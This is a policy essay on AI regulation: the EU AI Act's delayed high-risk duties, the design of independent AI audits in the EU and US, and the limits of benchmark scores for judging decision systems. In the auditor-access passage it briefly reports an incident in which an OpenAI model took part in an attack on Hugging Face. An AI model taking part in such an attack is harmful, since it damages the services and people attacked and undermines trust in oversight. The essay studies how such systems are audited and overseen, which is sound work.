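Supporters of the delay can argue that legal duties are arbitrary without a way to measure compliance. A provider that breaches the high-risk duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If its hiring software agreed with expert recruiters 85% of the time, an authority in Ireland might call that appropriate and one in Italy might not, and neither would be clearly wrong. The European Parliament and Council say they want to avoid such "divergent interpretation" between countries. A firm with ten employees might have to guess what counts as appropriate, while a large company could pay lawyers to defend its choices.

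Authorities might struggle too. To fine the provider, an authority would have to decide how accurate a hiring tool should be, find a way to measure that accuracy and defend both decisions in court. It might reasonably choose an easier case, and the duty would then go unenforced.

This argument is strongest for systems that may need an outside assessment. A provider of face-recognition software could be unable to sell a good product because nobody had written the standards or approved an assessor. The argument is weaker for hiring tools, whose providers assess themselves either way. Standards would also only partly reduce arbitrariness. If they contain no pass marks, the Irish and Italian authorities might agree on how to measure the software and still disagree about whether a score of 85% is enough.

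### The case against waiting

Opponents can reply that an elected legislature in effect let technical committees decide when its law would begin. The final dates are fixed, but legislators moved them largely because the committees were late. If late standards postpone a duty, companies that dislike it have less reason to help finish the standards. Who sits on the committees is a separate dispute, and in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman called for more openness about their work, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

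On this view, authorities and courts could have started with the Act's general duties and worked out their meaning case by case, as judges have done with "reasonable care". They do not need a set threshold to recognise a clear failure. For example, a provider that never tested its hiring tool on older applicants would struggle to defend its work under any sensible reading of the Act. Authorities could have pursued such providers from 2026 and left closer disputes, such as whether 85% accuracy is enough, until there were agreed ways to measure accuracy.

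The EU already enforces data-protection law without harmonised standards that create a presumption of compliance. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and its requirements include "fair" use of data and security "appropriate to the risk". The Dutch regulator used it to fine the tax authority over the childcare benefits affair. But the GDPR also supports the case for waiting for standards, because years passed between the tax authority's conduct and the fine, and a regulator can examine only a small share of the organisations that handle personal data.

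### The parts that did not wait

Other parts of the AI Act came into force without harmonised standards, so they offer a more direct test. The first prohibitions, such as the ban on inferring employees' emotions at work, are weak evidence about the high-risk duties, because many of them depend on whether a practice took place and not on how well the software works. The same is true of some transparency rules that apply from August 2026, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

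The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are a harder test, because they require providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. They have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). By October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Companies can instead follow a code of practice, although it gives them no presumption of conformity. General duties can evidently take effect without harmonised standards, but the code is itself a shared guide to compliance, so this example does not show that companies and authorities can do without any common procedure.

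The opponents' best evidence is in the amendment itself. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as any system for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose provider has not put "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place. These terms are about as open to interpretation as "an appropriate level of accuracy". No harmonised standard defines them, yet the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment became law.

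The European Parliament and Council give providers some guidance in recital 12. They list measures that could count as safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output. They add that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. But they give no figure for "sufficiently", so if a filter stops 98 of 100 attempts to produce such images, an authority will have to decide whether that is enough.

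The ban is too new to show whether authorities can enforce it. The severity of sexual abuse may also explain the hurry, since legislators may accept some legal uncertainty to stop it but not to regulate CV-scoring software. But that is a judgement about which harms are urgent, not a technical obstacle to applying a general duty.

The delay also covers duties that require no measurement. Under Article 26 of the Act, organisations must tell people when they use a stand-alone high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This duty now starts in December 2027 with the rest, although an employer does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant that software graded their CV.

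## Can independent auditors work before the criteria are agreed?

Independent auditors can do useful work before anyone agrees on criteria, but their findings will rarely let a legislature compare one company with another. This will soon be a practical problem in the US, where Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies have a month longer to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start before there is a standard to audit against. The "key areas" that the new controls must monitor also lack a full definition, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese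 report based on Semafor's coverage.

Most of the American plans concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and dangers such as models helping people make weapons. But auditors of hiring or benefits software face the same difficulty.

### Two kinds of examination

In an audit against fixed criteria, the auditor checks a system against a list written in advance. In an open investigation, the investigators start from a question, such as what a system does or why it failed, and choose their methods as they learn more.

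Congress relied on the second kind in the 1980s, when it investigated a flight-booking system that American Airlines had extended to other airlines. An audit had found that the system put American's own flights at the top of any search, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president did not deny it, and called the resulting market share "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system". Regulations followed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors. Nobody needed an agreed measure of bias in search results, because the company admitted what it had done. But Congress could not learn from the finding whether a rival's booking system was any fairer.

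Suppose two investigators each examine a different hiring tool. One reads the code and finds that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment. The other submits 10,000 invented CVs and finds that the tool gives older people lower scores. A legislature could ban either practice on this evidence. But it could not say which tool is better overall, or conclude that the first tool treats older people fairly, because nobody tested the first tool for that.

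If both investigators had worked from the same list, the legislature could compare their results, but it would learn nothing about faults missing from the list. In most audits that the law now requires, the auditor has criteria, but they are either very general or partly written by the company under audit.

### Company accounts after 1933

American company accounts are the best-known case of a legislature requiring audits before standards were agreed. At a Senate hearing in 1933, four years after the stock market crash, Arthur Carter, who led the New York accountants' society, argued for private auditors. Senator Alben Barkley asked him who audited the accountants, and Carter replied, "Our conscience." Later that year, Congress passed the Securities Act, which required most companies selling new shares or bonds to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. A second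 law, in 1934, created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it require certified annual accounts from companies listed on an exchange.

Accountants had customs at the time, but no settled body of rules. The SEC had the power to write rules but left most of the work to the profession. In 1938 it announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if their methods lacked "substantial authoritative support", which gave accountants a strong reason to agree on what was acceptable. A committee of the profession began publishing recommended methods the next year. A board replaced the committee in 1959, and the independent Financial Accounting Standards Board took over in 1973, forty years after the first federal securities law.

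In 1938 investigators discovered that the president of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, was a convicted swindler living under a false name. About $19 million of the company's $87 million in assets did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the stock in the warehouses or written to the supposed customers, because normal practice required neither. Accountants learned from this failure what an audit should include, and in 1939 the profession made both checks standard.

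Making companies' accounts comparable took much longer. In 1962 Congress let businesses that bought new equipment deduct up to 7% of the price from their tax bill. A company that bought a $1 million machine with a ten-year life could save $70,000. It could add the whole sum to its profit in the first year, or add $7,000 a year for ten years. The accounting board chose the second method, but several of the largest accounting firms refused to enforce it, and the SEC accepted both methods. The board gave up in 1964. When it tried again in 1971, Congress passed a law that let companies choose. Two companies with identical machines could thus report first-year profits $63,000 apart, and honest auditors could approve both sets of accounts.

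This history supports starting early, but accountants in 1933 had several advantages over AI auditors today. They could draw on centuries of bookkeeping practice, and every account was in dollars. States already licensed them, and the new law let investors sue them over false accounts they had certified. AI auditors lack agreed rules and often lack an agreed unit of measurement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that designing tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know "remains notoriously difficult", and that people agree little about which risks matter most.

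### Platform audits in Europe

The EU has more recent experience with auditors who work from broad duties. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to choose and pay an independent auditor to examine them at least once a year. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the company has assessed "systemic risks", such as harm to public debate or to children, and taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The auditor must give a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion, and the company must publish the report, though it may remove confidential passages.

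The first reports came out in late 2024, from auditors with quite different backgrounds. Ernst & Young audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, a business consultancy, and the Wikimedia Foundation hired Holistic AI, which specialises in testing AI, to audit Wikipedia. The accounting firms largely adapted their usual methods, such as testing whether a company has internal controls and whether staff follow them. Where the Act leaves a word undefined, platforms often supplied their own definition or target, and the auditor tested them against it.

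The Act requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" way, for instance. Suppose that one platform defines this as 24 hours and another as seven days, and that each auditor expects the platform to meet its own limit in 95% of cases:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own definition of "timely" | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Share of reports handled within that limit | 90% | 96% |
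| Auditor's conclusion | Negative | Positive |
| Typical wait for a user | Under a day | Perhaps several days |

A member of the European Parliament who read only the conclusions would think platform B was doing better. Someone who read both reports in full could see that the definitions differed and correct for that, which is a good argument for making companies publish more than the conclusions.

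The overall opinions help even less. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that breaks one minor duty gets the same result as one that breaks twenty. In the first round, some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties the Commission was then investigating, which was understandable but left gaps on some of the most disputed questions.

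These audits still produce some of the debate that Bovens considers part of accountability. A company that receives recommendations has a month to say how it will carry them out or justify not doing so. Platforms must also give their auditors the relevant data and answer their questions, but auditors cannot impose penalties. The first fine under the Act came from a Commission investigation of X that began in December 2023, before the first audit reports. Two years later, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for misleading users about which accounts it had verified.

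### What American states require

California and New York both require the largest AI developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, but neither state requires an audit. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that New York's law leaves the use of outside assessors almost entirely to the developer.

Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe each failure and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary. A developer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million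 for a repeat violation.

The Illinois audit is to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from accounting. Those standards tell an auditor how to plan the work and how much evidence to collect, but not how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The developer also writes part of the criteria. The law requires it to comply with its own framework, which has to set the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous. If one developer chose a cautious threshold and another a lax one, both could pass.

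In September 2026 California enacted two laws on auditors, but neither requires anyone to use one. The first, SB 813, tells a state agency to create a system by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Each applicant must propose its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent. A designated organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarising its methods and any change in its funding that bears on its independence, but the law does not require it to report what it found at the companies it examined.

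The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor must give its report to the audited company, so a legislator who wanted to read it would have to ask that company or rely on another law.

| | Who picks the auditor | Who sets the criteria | What the public gets | Could a legislature compare developers? |
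|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York frontier laws | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer's safety framework | No |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The law, general auditing standards and the developer's own framework | A redacted report with a summary | Only on duties that the law itself spells out |
| California's designated verifiers, from 2028 | Any company that chooses to hire one | Each verifier, subject to the agency's approval of the verifier | The agency's requirements for verifiers | Only if verifiers use the same methods and publish the results |

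A New York State Senate bill would reserve some work on developers' annual reports for verifiers accredited by a state office. The office would review its regulations every year and update them as scientists learned more about catastrophic risks, so the criteria could improve without a new law each time.

### Federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three leading bills proposed in Congress, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

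The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and have the government set the safety standards. This bill would make results easiest for legislators to compare, because one body would test every developer against the same standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but would rely on independent verification organisations for the assessments. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also use such organisations, but without binding federal safety standards. Two verifiers could therefore apply different tests to similar models and reach opposite conclusions without breaking a federal standard.

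Even comparable results help voters only if someone publishes them. Trahan worked on an earlier draft with a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte. According to the *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), that draft would have let state attorneys general opt to receive all the non-public information from audits and verification. This might have helped courts and regulators a good deal, but it would have given journalists very little. MLex (2026) reports that the Trump administration has been criticised for keeping private the details of a voluntary assessment programme it promised in June.

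The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists several designs that go beyond these bills. Outsiders could audit particular uses of AI, or a market of assessors could certify models. A single independent or partly independent body could do all the testing. The government could approve systems before release, or outsiders could work inside the companies. A single tester would make comparison easier, but a mistake in its method would affect every result.

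### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and vague criteria make this worse because leniency is then much harder to punish. An accountant who ignores a clear rule can lose their licence, but an AI auditor who calls a doubtful safeguard "adequate" has only made a generous judgement.

California's laws address the most obvious conflicts of interest. A designated verifier may charge the company it examines a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred them from taking a job there for twelve months afterwards, but lawmakers removed that restriction. An auditor could therefore finish a favourable report in June and join the company in July, as long as they had not discussed the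 job before the audit ended.

Investigators may also need access to the company's models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The inquiry used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. This does not show that METR's conclusions were wrong. But an investigator who can't afford that much access can examine such an incident only if the company agrees to help, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

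The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each company. Because companies would not choose their auditors, an auditor could write a harsh report without losing the client. The proposal's main weakness is that companies would opt in to the fees, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out unless a law or its customers pushed it to join.

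Government evaluators would not need the company's money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might test them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. It also warns that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. The Federation of American Scientists, however, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and that private auditors under public supervision would be better protected from it.

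The best choice of auditor may depend on the number of systems. A government laboratory could plausibly examine five developers, but not every employer that uses hiring software. Workday alone has more than 11,500 customers, and each may use the software's grades differently. Even if government testers examine frontier models, overseers of decision systems will probably need private auditors, or their own analysts working from records that employers file.

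### Access and evidence

Independent auditors with plenty of access can still produce reports of little use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this concern and discusses how to make the results useful now that key AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators into their operations.

Even if nobody has agreed on a pass mark, an auditor can report how many tests they ran, how they chose them and what would have counted as a serious failure. Readers need these details to interpret a finding such as "no serious failures". If a system fails seriously in 2% of cases, an auditor who ran 50 tests would have better than a one-in-three chance of seeing no serious failures, while an auditor who ran 5,000 would expect to see about 100. The same finding is therefore much stronger evidence after 5,000 tests than after 50.

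Access is still valuable. Dutch auditors found that six of nine organisations did not know which staff could use an algorithm and its data, and they could hardly have learned this from outside. An auditor can make that kind of finding with access to the organisation and a few good questions, but needs much more to support claims about how often a system fails or whom it fails.

Anthropic's proposal, which the California committee summarises, would require each large developer to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's full risk report, test its most capable models and question its staff. In a published review, it would assess the report's reasoning, criticise any improper redactions and state where it disagreed. It would generally be free to publish its concerns, as long as it protected confidential information.

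This would give different developers' reviews a similar form without requiring a common metric. It would also let an evaluator disagree in public, which an auditor limited to "compliant" or "not compliant" cannot easily do. But each evaluator would start from a report written by the developer, about tests the developer had largely chosen. Anthropic also has an interest in the design because it is one of the companies evaluators would examine.

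### Standards first or auditors first

Those who want standards first argue that bad audits could discredit good ones. When California lawmakers discussed the register of auditors, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, called it "premature". She said that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that a register without them would "breed distrust", according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied by comparing AI auditing to accounting, saying that business would not work without audited financial statements. Both had a point. American companies benefited from audited accounts before the rules were settled, but auditors also missed the fraud at McKesson & Robbins.

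An earlier version of SB 813 would have met part of the Chamber's objection by creating a state commission similar to an audit standards board. Its seven members would have included the attorney general, the president of the state's accountancy board, and representatives of AI companies, workers and civil society. It would have written minimum standards for checking whether a system complied with the law, and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. Lawmakers dropped the commission before the bill passed (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final law, the agency must consult working groups and consider existing standards, but each verifier proposes its own metrics.

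Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, has argued for leaving room to experiment. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said of an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". Freedman wants independent verifiers to compete and to answer for real-world results. This makes sense if customers prefer strict verifiers, but a developer that may choose any verifier, or none, might prefer the most lenient one that still looks respectable. Auditors of hiring tools in New York City reported the related problem that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

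In 2024, Anthropic made a better argument for starting early. It expected some kind of outside testing to become a legal requirement, but thought the appropriate standards were not obvious. It concluded that the way to find them was to build a trial system and study the results. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, with the power to block models that fail. A regulator could start testing before it set the pass mark. But if it blocked models from the first day, it would need a pass mark by then or have to defend each refusal individually.

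In accounting, early audits led to common standards partly because the SEC could reject accounts that used unsupported methods. It also received the accounts of every listed company, so it could see where they differed. California's agency will be able to suspend or remove a verifier that ignores appropriate standards, but it can't require a developer to hire one, and it may never see most of the results. Illinois will receive an audit from every large developer. If it compares the audits, it could find out within a few years which terms auditors interpret differently and ask the legislature to define those first.

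### Whether audits protect the companies

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of large technology companies, rejects the assumption that audits should be the main remedy. In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), it argued that audits can entrench the power of the companies they examine. Audits encourage lawmakers to treat harm as a technical fault that a company can fix, and draw attention away from whether anyone should use the system or whether the company has too much power. If auditors also rely on the industry for data, tools and money, the industry may shape the tests.

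The Center for Democracy and Technology shares part of this concern, but wants to improve outside assessment rather than replace it. It warns that a poorly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, under an early version of SB 813, if a certified AI system injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The victim would probably have had no access to the tests behind the certificate. In the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The developer can still show the audit to a jury, but the court doesn't presume that the developer took reasonable care.

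Audits could also give large companies an advantage over small ones. A $200,000 audit would take 10% of the annual revenue of a supplier with sales of $2 million, but 0.02% for one with sales of $1 billion. Legislators can limit this effect. The Illinois duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and lawmakers could pay for smaller suppliers' audits from a common fund. However, if employers came to expect an audit from every supplier of hiring software, small firms would have to pay for one even if the law did not require it.

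A legislature can still take stronger action after an audit. Dutch auditors criticised the police's crime-prediction system, and members of parliament then used the findings to question the justice minister. Without the audit, they would have known less about the system and found it harder to argue for ending it. AI Now's objection is stronger when a government offers audits as an alternative to a ban or to liability. If a fraud model meets every criterion in an audit, the benefits agency can truthfully tell parliament that the model passed. But the audit didn't cover whether the agency should score claimants for fraud at all, and parliament may still decide that it shouldn't.

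## Do AI benchmarks tell the public what it needs to know?

AI benchmarks measure how well a model does a fixed set of tasks, but they give the public little information about how a decision system that uses the model treats people. Two honest testers can get different scores for the same model, and a score may not measure what the benchmark's name suggests. Benchmarks still appeal to lawmakers and auditors who have no agreed criteria, because each one provides a ready-made score.

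### How testers produce a score

GPQA-Diamond is one of the simpler benchmarks. It consists of 198 hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, describes what a tester has to do:

1. Write a prompt, the text that tells the model how to answer.
2. Choose settings such as the "temperature", which controls how much the model's wording varies by chance.
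3. Connect to the model, usually through its developer or another company that hosts it.
4. Run a program that finds the chosen letter in each reply and compares it with the correct one.
5. Calculate the share of correct answers, usually as an average over several runs.

Epoch AI found that four common programs for running this test use four different prompts and three default temperatures. When it varied the prompt and temperature on a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance could explain that spread, because scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the set-up the same.

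With so few questions, it also matters what the score is supposed to describe. In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmarks. Its announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", how well a model does on the test's questions, from "generalized accuracy", how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. A model that gets 77% of the 198 questions right could plausibly score from about 71% to 83% on a much larger set. So even if one model clearly beats another on the test, there may be no good reason to expect the same result on new questions.

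### One benchmark, several tests

The choices matter more when a model has to carry out a task than when it answers multiple-choice questions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems. The model edits the code using a "scaffold", software that gives it tools and carries out its commands, and automatic tests check whether the edit works. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, two models from 2025.

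Companies have published SWE-bench Verified scores from tests run in different ways. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. It tested Claude 4 on all 500 problems and removed the planning tool. It averaged Claude Opus 4.6's score over 25 trials and Opus 4.7's over 5, while Google averaged Gemini 3's over 10. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 problems, and Epoch AI attributes the omissions to trouble with the software environment.

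Leaving out 23 of a benchmark's 500 problems can noticeably change a model's score. If a model solves 358 of the remaining 477, it scores 75%. Had the tester included the other 23, the score could have been anything from 71.6%, if the model failed them all, to 76.2%, if it solved them all. Rival companies often announce differences smaller than this 4.6-point range as progress.

How testers count attempts can have a much larger effect. If a model solves each problem half the time, a tester who reports the share of attempts that succeed will get about 50%, while one who counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds will get about 94%. OpenAI has changed its method for AIME, an American mathematics exam. It chose o1's answers by a vote among 64 attempts and o3's by a vote among 8. It later reported results for GPT-5 with tools, but warned readers not to compare them directly with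 results from models without tools.

Even the way a tester connects to a model can change its score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service conversations, differed by 23 percentage points depending on the interface used. Epoch AI found that some hosting companies cut answers short or returned nothing. It counted failed requests as wrong answers in that experiment, so connection problems could lower a model's score. Some benchmarks also use a second AI model to mark the answers, and the choice of that model may affect the score.

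### What benchmarks do well

Many of these problems became known because outsiders can repeat the tests. If two published scores differ, anyone with access to the model and the questions can try to find out why. Epoch AI found that developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores agree with those from independent runs. A journalist has no comparable way to check a supplier's claim that its hiring software is "fair".

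Benchmarks are also cheap and quick to run. A benefits agency could write 300 questions about its own rules, put them to five chatbots and have results within days. It could rerun the questions whenever a supplier changed the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* therefore recommends such tests to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money, but notes that the tests cannot meet every need.

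Outside checking depends on permission to test. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe a law school whose licence for an AI product prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. A small council might miss such a clause or lack the bargaining power to remove it.

### Whether the tests measure what they claim

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the validity of benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences and used keywords to narrow them to 2,189. An AI model screened out most of those, and 29 experts then selected and reviewed the final 445. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators claimed about the result.

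| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53% |
| A margin of error or a statistical test | 16% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were for concepts that people define in conflicting ways, such as "harmlessness". More than a quarter of the benchmarks took at least some of their tasks from whatever material was easy to find. This can distort a test in ways that aren't clear from its name. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles large numbers.

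Problems often arise when people interpret a benchmark score too broadly. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of that subject, but they are more doubtful when its users treat a high score as evidence of general logical reasoning. A minister who hears that a model "reasons" better than most graduates might understandably but wrongly expect it to be able to weigh conflicting evidence in a benefit claim.

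The percentages are fairly rough. Second reviewers checked a random sample of 46 papers, and agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it misses many tests that companies have developed themselves. But the gaps are too large for disagreement among reviewers to explain. Five in six benchmarks reported no margin of error, which is a yes-or-no check that leaves little room for disagreement.

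Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which include defining what a benchmark is meant to measure, choosing representative tasks, using statistics to compare models and studying models' errors. They also ask benchmark creators to explain why their test is a good measure of something that matters outside the test.

### Turning "fair treatment" into a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft Research, argue in *Position* that the reasoning often goes wrong because AI researchers tend to jump from a vague idea straight to a test. Two popular benchmarks for stereotypes, for example, relied on online workers without defining a stereotype precisely, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. They borrow their method from political scientists, who have long had to measure disputed ideas such as democracy.

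Their method has four levels. An agency that wanted to know whether its software treats benefit claimants fairly might work through them like this:

1. It starts with a loose concept. To a minister, "fair treatment" may mean the same rules for everyone. A claimant may care more about a quick answer and a letter that makes sense.
2. It chooses a defined concept. The agency decides to measure how often it refuses people who are entitled to the benefit, and whether this happens more often to people who are not native speakers of the country's language.
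3. It builds an instrument. Two experienced officials decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the first decision, following written instructions, and a third settles any disagreement.
4. It obtains measurements, which are the rates of wrongful refusal for each group.

Before using the figures, the agency should also check whether each level matches the one before it. Suppose the officials find that 1,000 people in the sample were entitled to the benefit. To save money, a manager suggests replacing the officials' work with a count of successful appeals, which the agency already has.

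| | Native speakers (800) | Other claimants (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused, according to the officials | 40 (5%) | 18 (9%) |
| Won on appeal | 20 (2.5%) | 4 (2%) |

The officials' figures show that the agency wrongly refuses non-native speakers almost twice as often as native speakers. The count of successful appeals makes it look as if the agency treats non-native speakers slightly better, perhaps because fewer of them understood the refusal letter. Both counts are accurate, but successful appeals are a poor instrument for this definition. Comparing the results of two instruments is one of several checks that Wallach and colleagues recommend.

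Keeping the definition separate from the instrument also lets more people take part. A claimants' group can argue that a correct decision is still unfair if it takes six months, and ask the agency to include delay in its definition. It would struggle to make the same point by reading the code that calculates a score. People with different ideas of fairness may never agree on a definition, but they can see what the agency's leaves out. Wallach and colleagues also warn that a measure that works in one place may fail in another, so a second agency could not assume that the same definition and instrument would suit its own claimants.

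### From a model's score to a system's effect

A decision about a person usually takes many steps, and small errors accumulate. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark for deciding insurance claims, tests models on both single judgements and the final payout. It found that accurate single judgements did not guarantee correct decisions on whole claims. If a claim depends on ten separate judgements and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, it will get all ten right in only about 74% of claims. Real claims may be harder, because evidence can be missing or contradictory.

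A model's effect also depends on the organisation that uses it. A fraud model might be right about 95% of honest claimants and 95% of cheats in the supplier's tests. If a city uses it with the same accuracy on 10,000 claimants, of whom 100 are cheating, it will flag 95 of the cheats and 495 of the 9,900 honest people, so about 84% of the people it flags will be honest.

The supplier could advertise the same 95% however the city uses the model, but what happens to those 495 honest claimants depends on the city. If it stops their payments at once, they all lose money. If staff first check each file and clear nine in ten of the honest claimants, about 50 lose money, and a quick appeal might restore some of their payments. The city could also raise the score at which the model flags someone, which would spare more honest people but miss more cheats.

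In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority harmed families by reclaiming their allowances, and no benchmark of its risk model would have measured that harm.

A low score can still be useful to an overseer. If a chatbot misstates an agency's rules when answering a third of simple questions, a legislator can ask why the agency bought it. A high score is weaker evidence, because the system can fail at any later stage.

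### Evaluation that the law already requires

Ho and colleagues argue that governments already have the legal tools to find out how AI systems perform in use, and they point to three parts of US federal law. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results and report on them. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to list important questions about their programmes and plan studies to answer them. Procurement rules let agencies test a product before they commit to it and hold the supplier to quality standards afterwards.

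Annual performance measures are cheap enough to use for every system. In quality assurance, staff monitor a system's work after launch and can detect whether it has got worse. Pilots and randomised trials cost more, but a trial can show what difference a system makes by comparing work done with and without it. A benchmark might show that a model recognises a disease accurately, but finding out whether doctors who use the model misdiagnose fewer patients requires comparing them with doctors who don't.

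Agencies have made little use of these laws to evaluate AI. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI that affected people's rights in 2024, but its evaluation plan for 2025 did not mention AI. The department's system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo beat all its performance targets. The targets covered measures such as how often the system was running and the value of the drugs it helped to seize, but not how many innocent travellers it flagged.

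The Social Security Administration planned to use automation to speed up disability claims, but its performance plan included almost nothing about how it would measure the tools' accuracy. The agency also relaxed its target for speed. It aimed to process claims in an average of 164 days in 2023, took 218, and set its 2025 goal at 215.

Some agencies also lack the staff for evaluation. The Treasury employs more than 100,000 people, but fewer than five work on evaluation full-time. Separate White House guidance requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, but a president can withdraw it. Ho and colleagues want agencies to prioritize studying such systems and to pay for independent evaluators. They also want Congress or the White House to declare "no testing" clauses unenforceable in contracts for systems that affect people's rights or safety.

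This approach would help a legislature oversee a programme without a shared metric, because each agency would measure its results against its own goals. It would not stop agencies from choosing easy goals or let legislators compare agencies. The laws also apply only to federal agencies, so they would not help someone rejected by a private employer's software.

### Two trials in benefits offices

One of the few trials with published numbers comes from Colorado, where Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool with the state's labour department (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). Ho and Martin worked on this study too. When someone claims unemployment benefit after leaving a job, an official often has to send further questions to the worker or the employer. The tool, a small language model running on the state's own secure system, drafted those questions.

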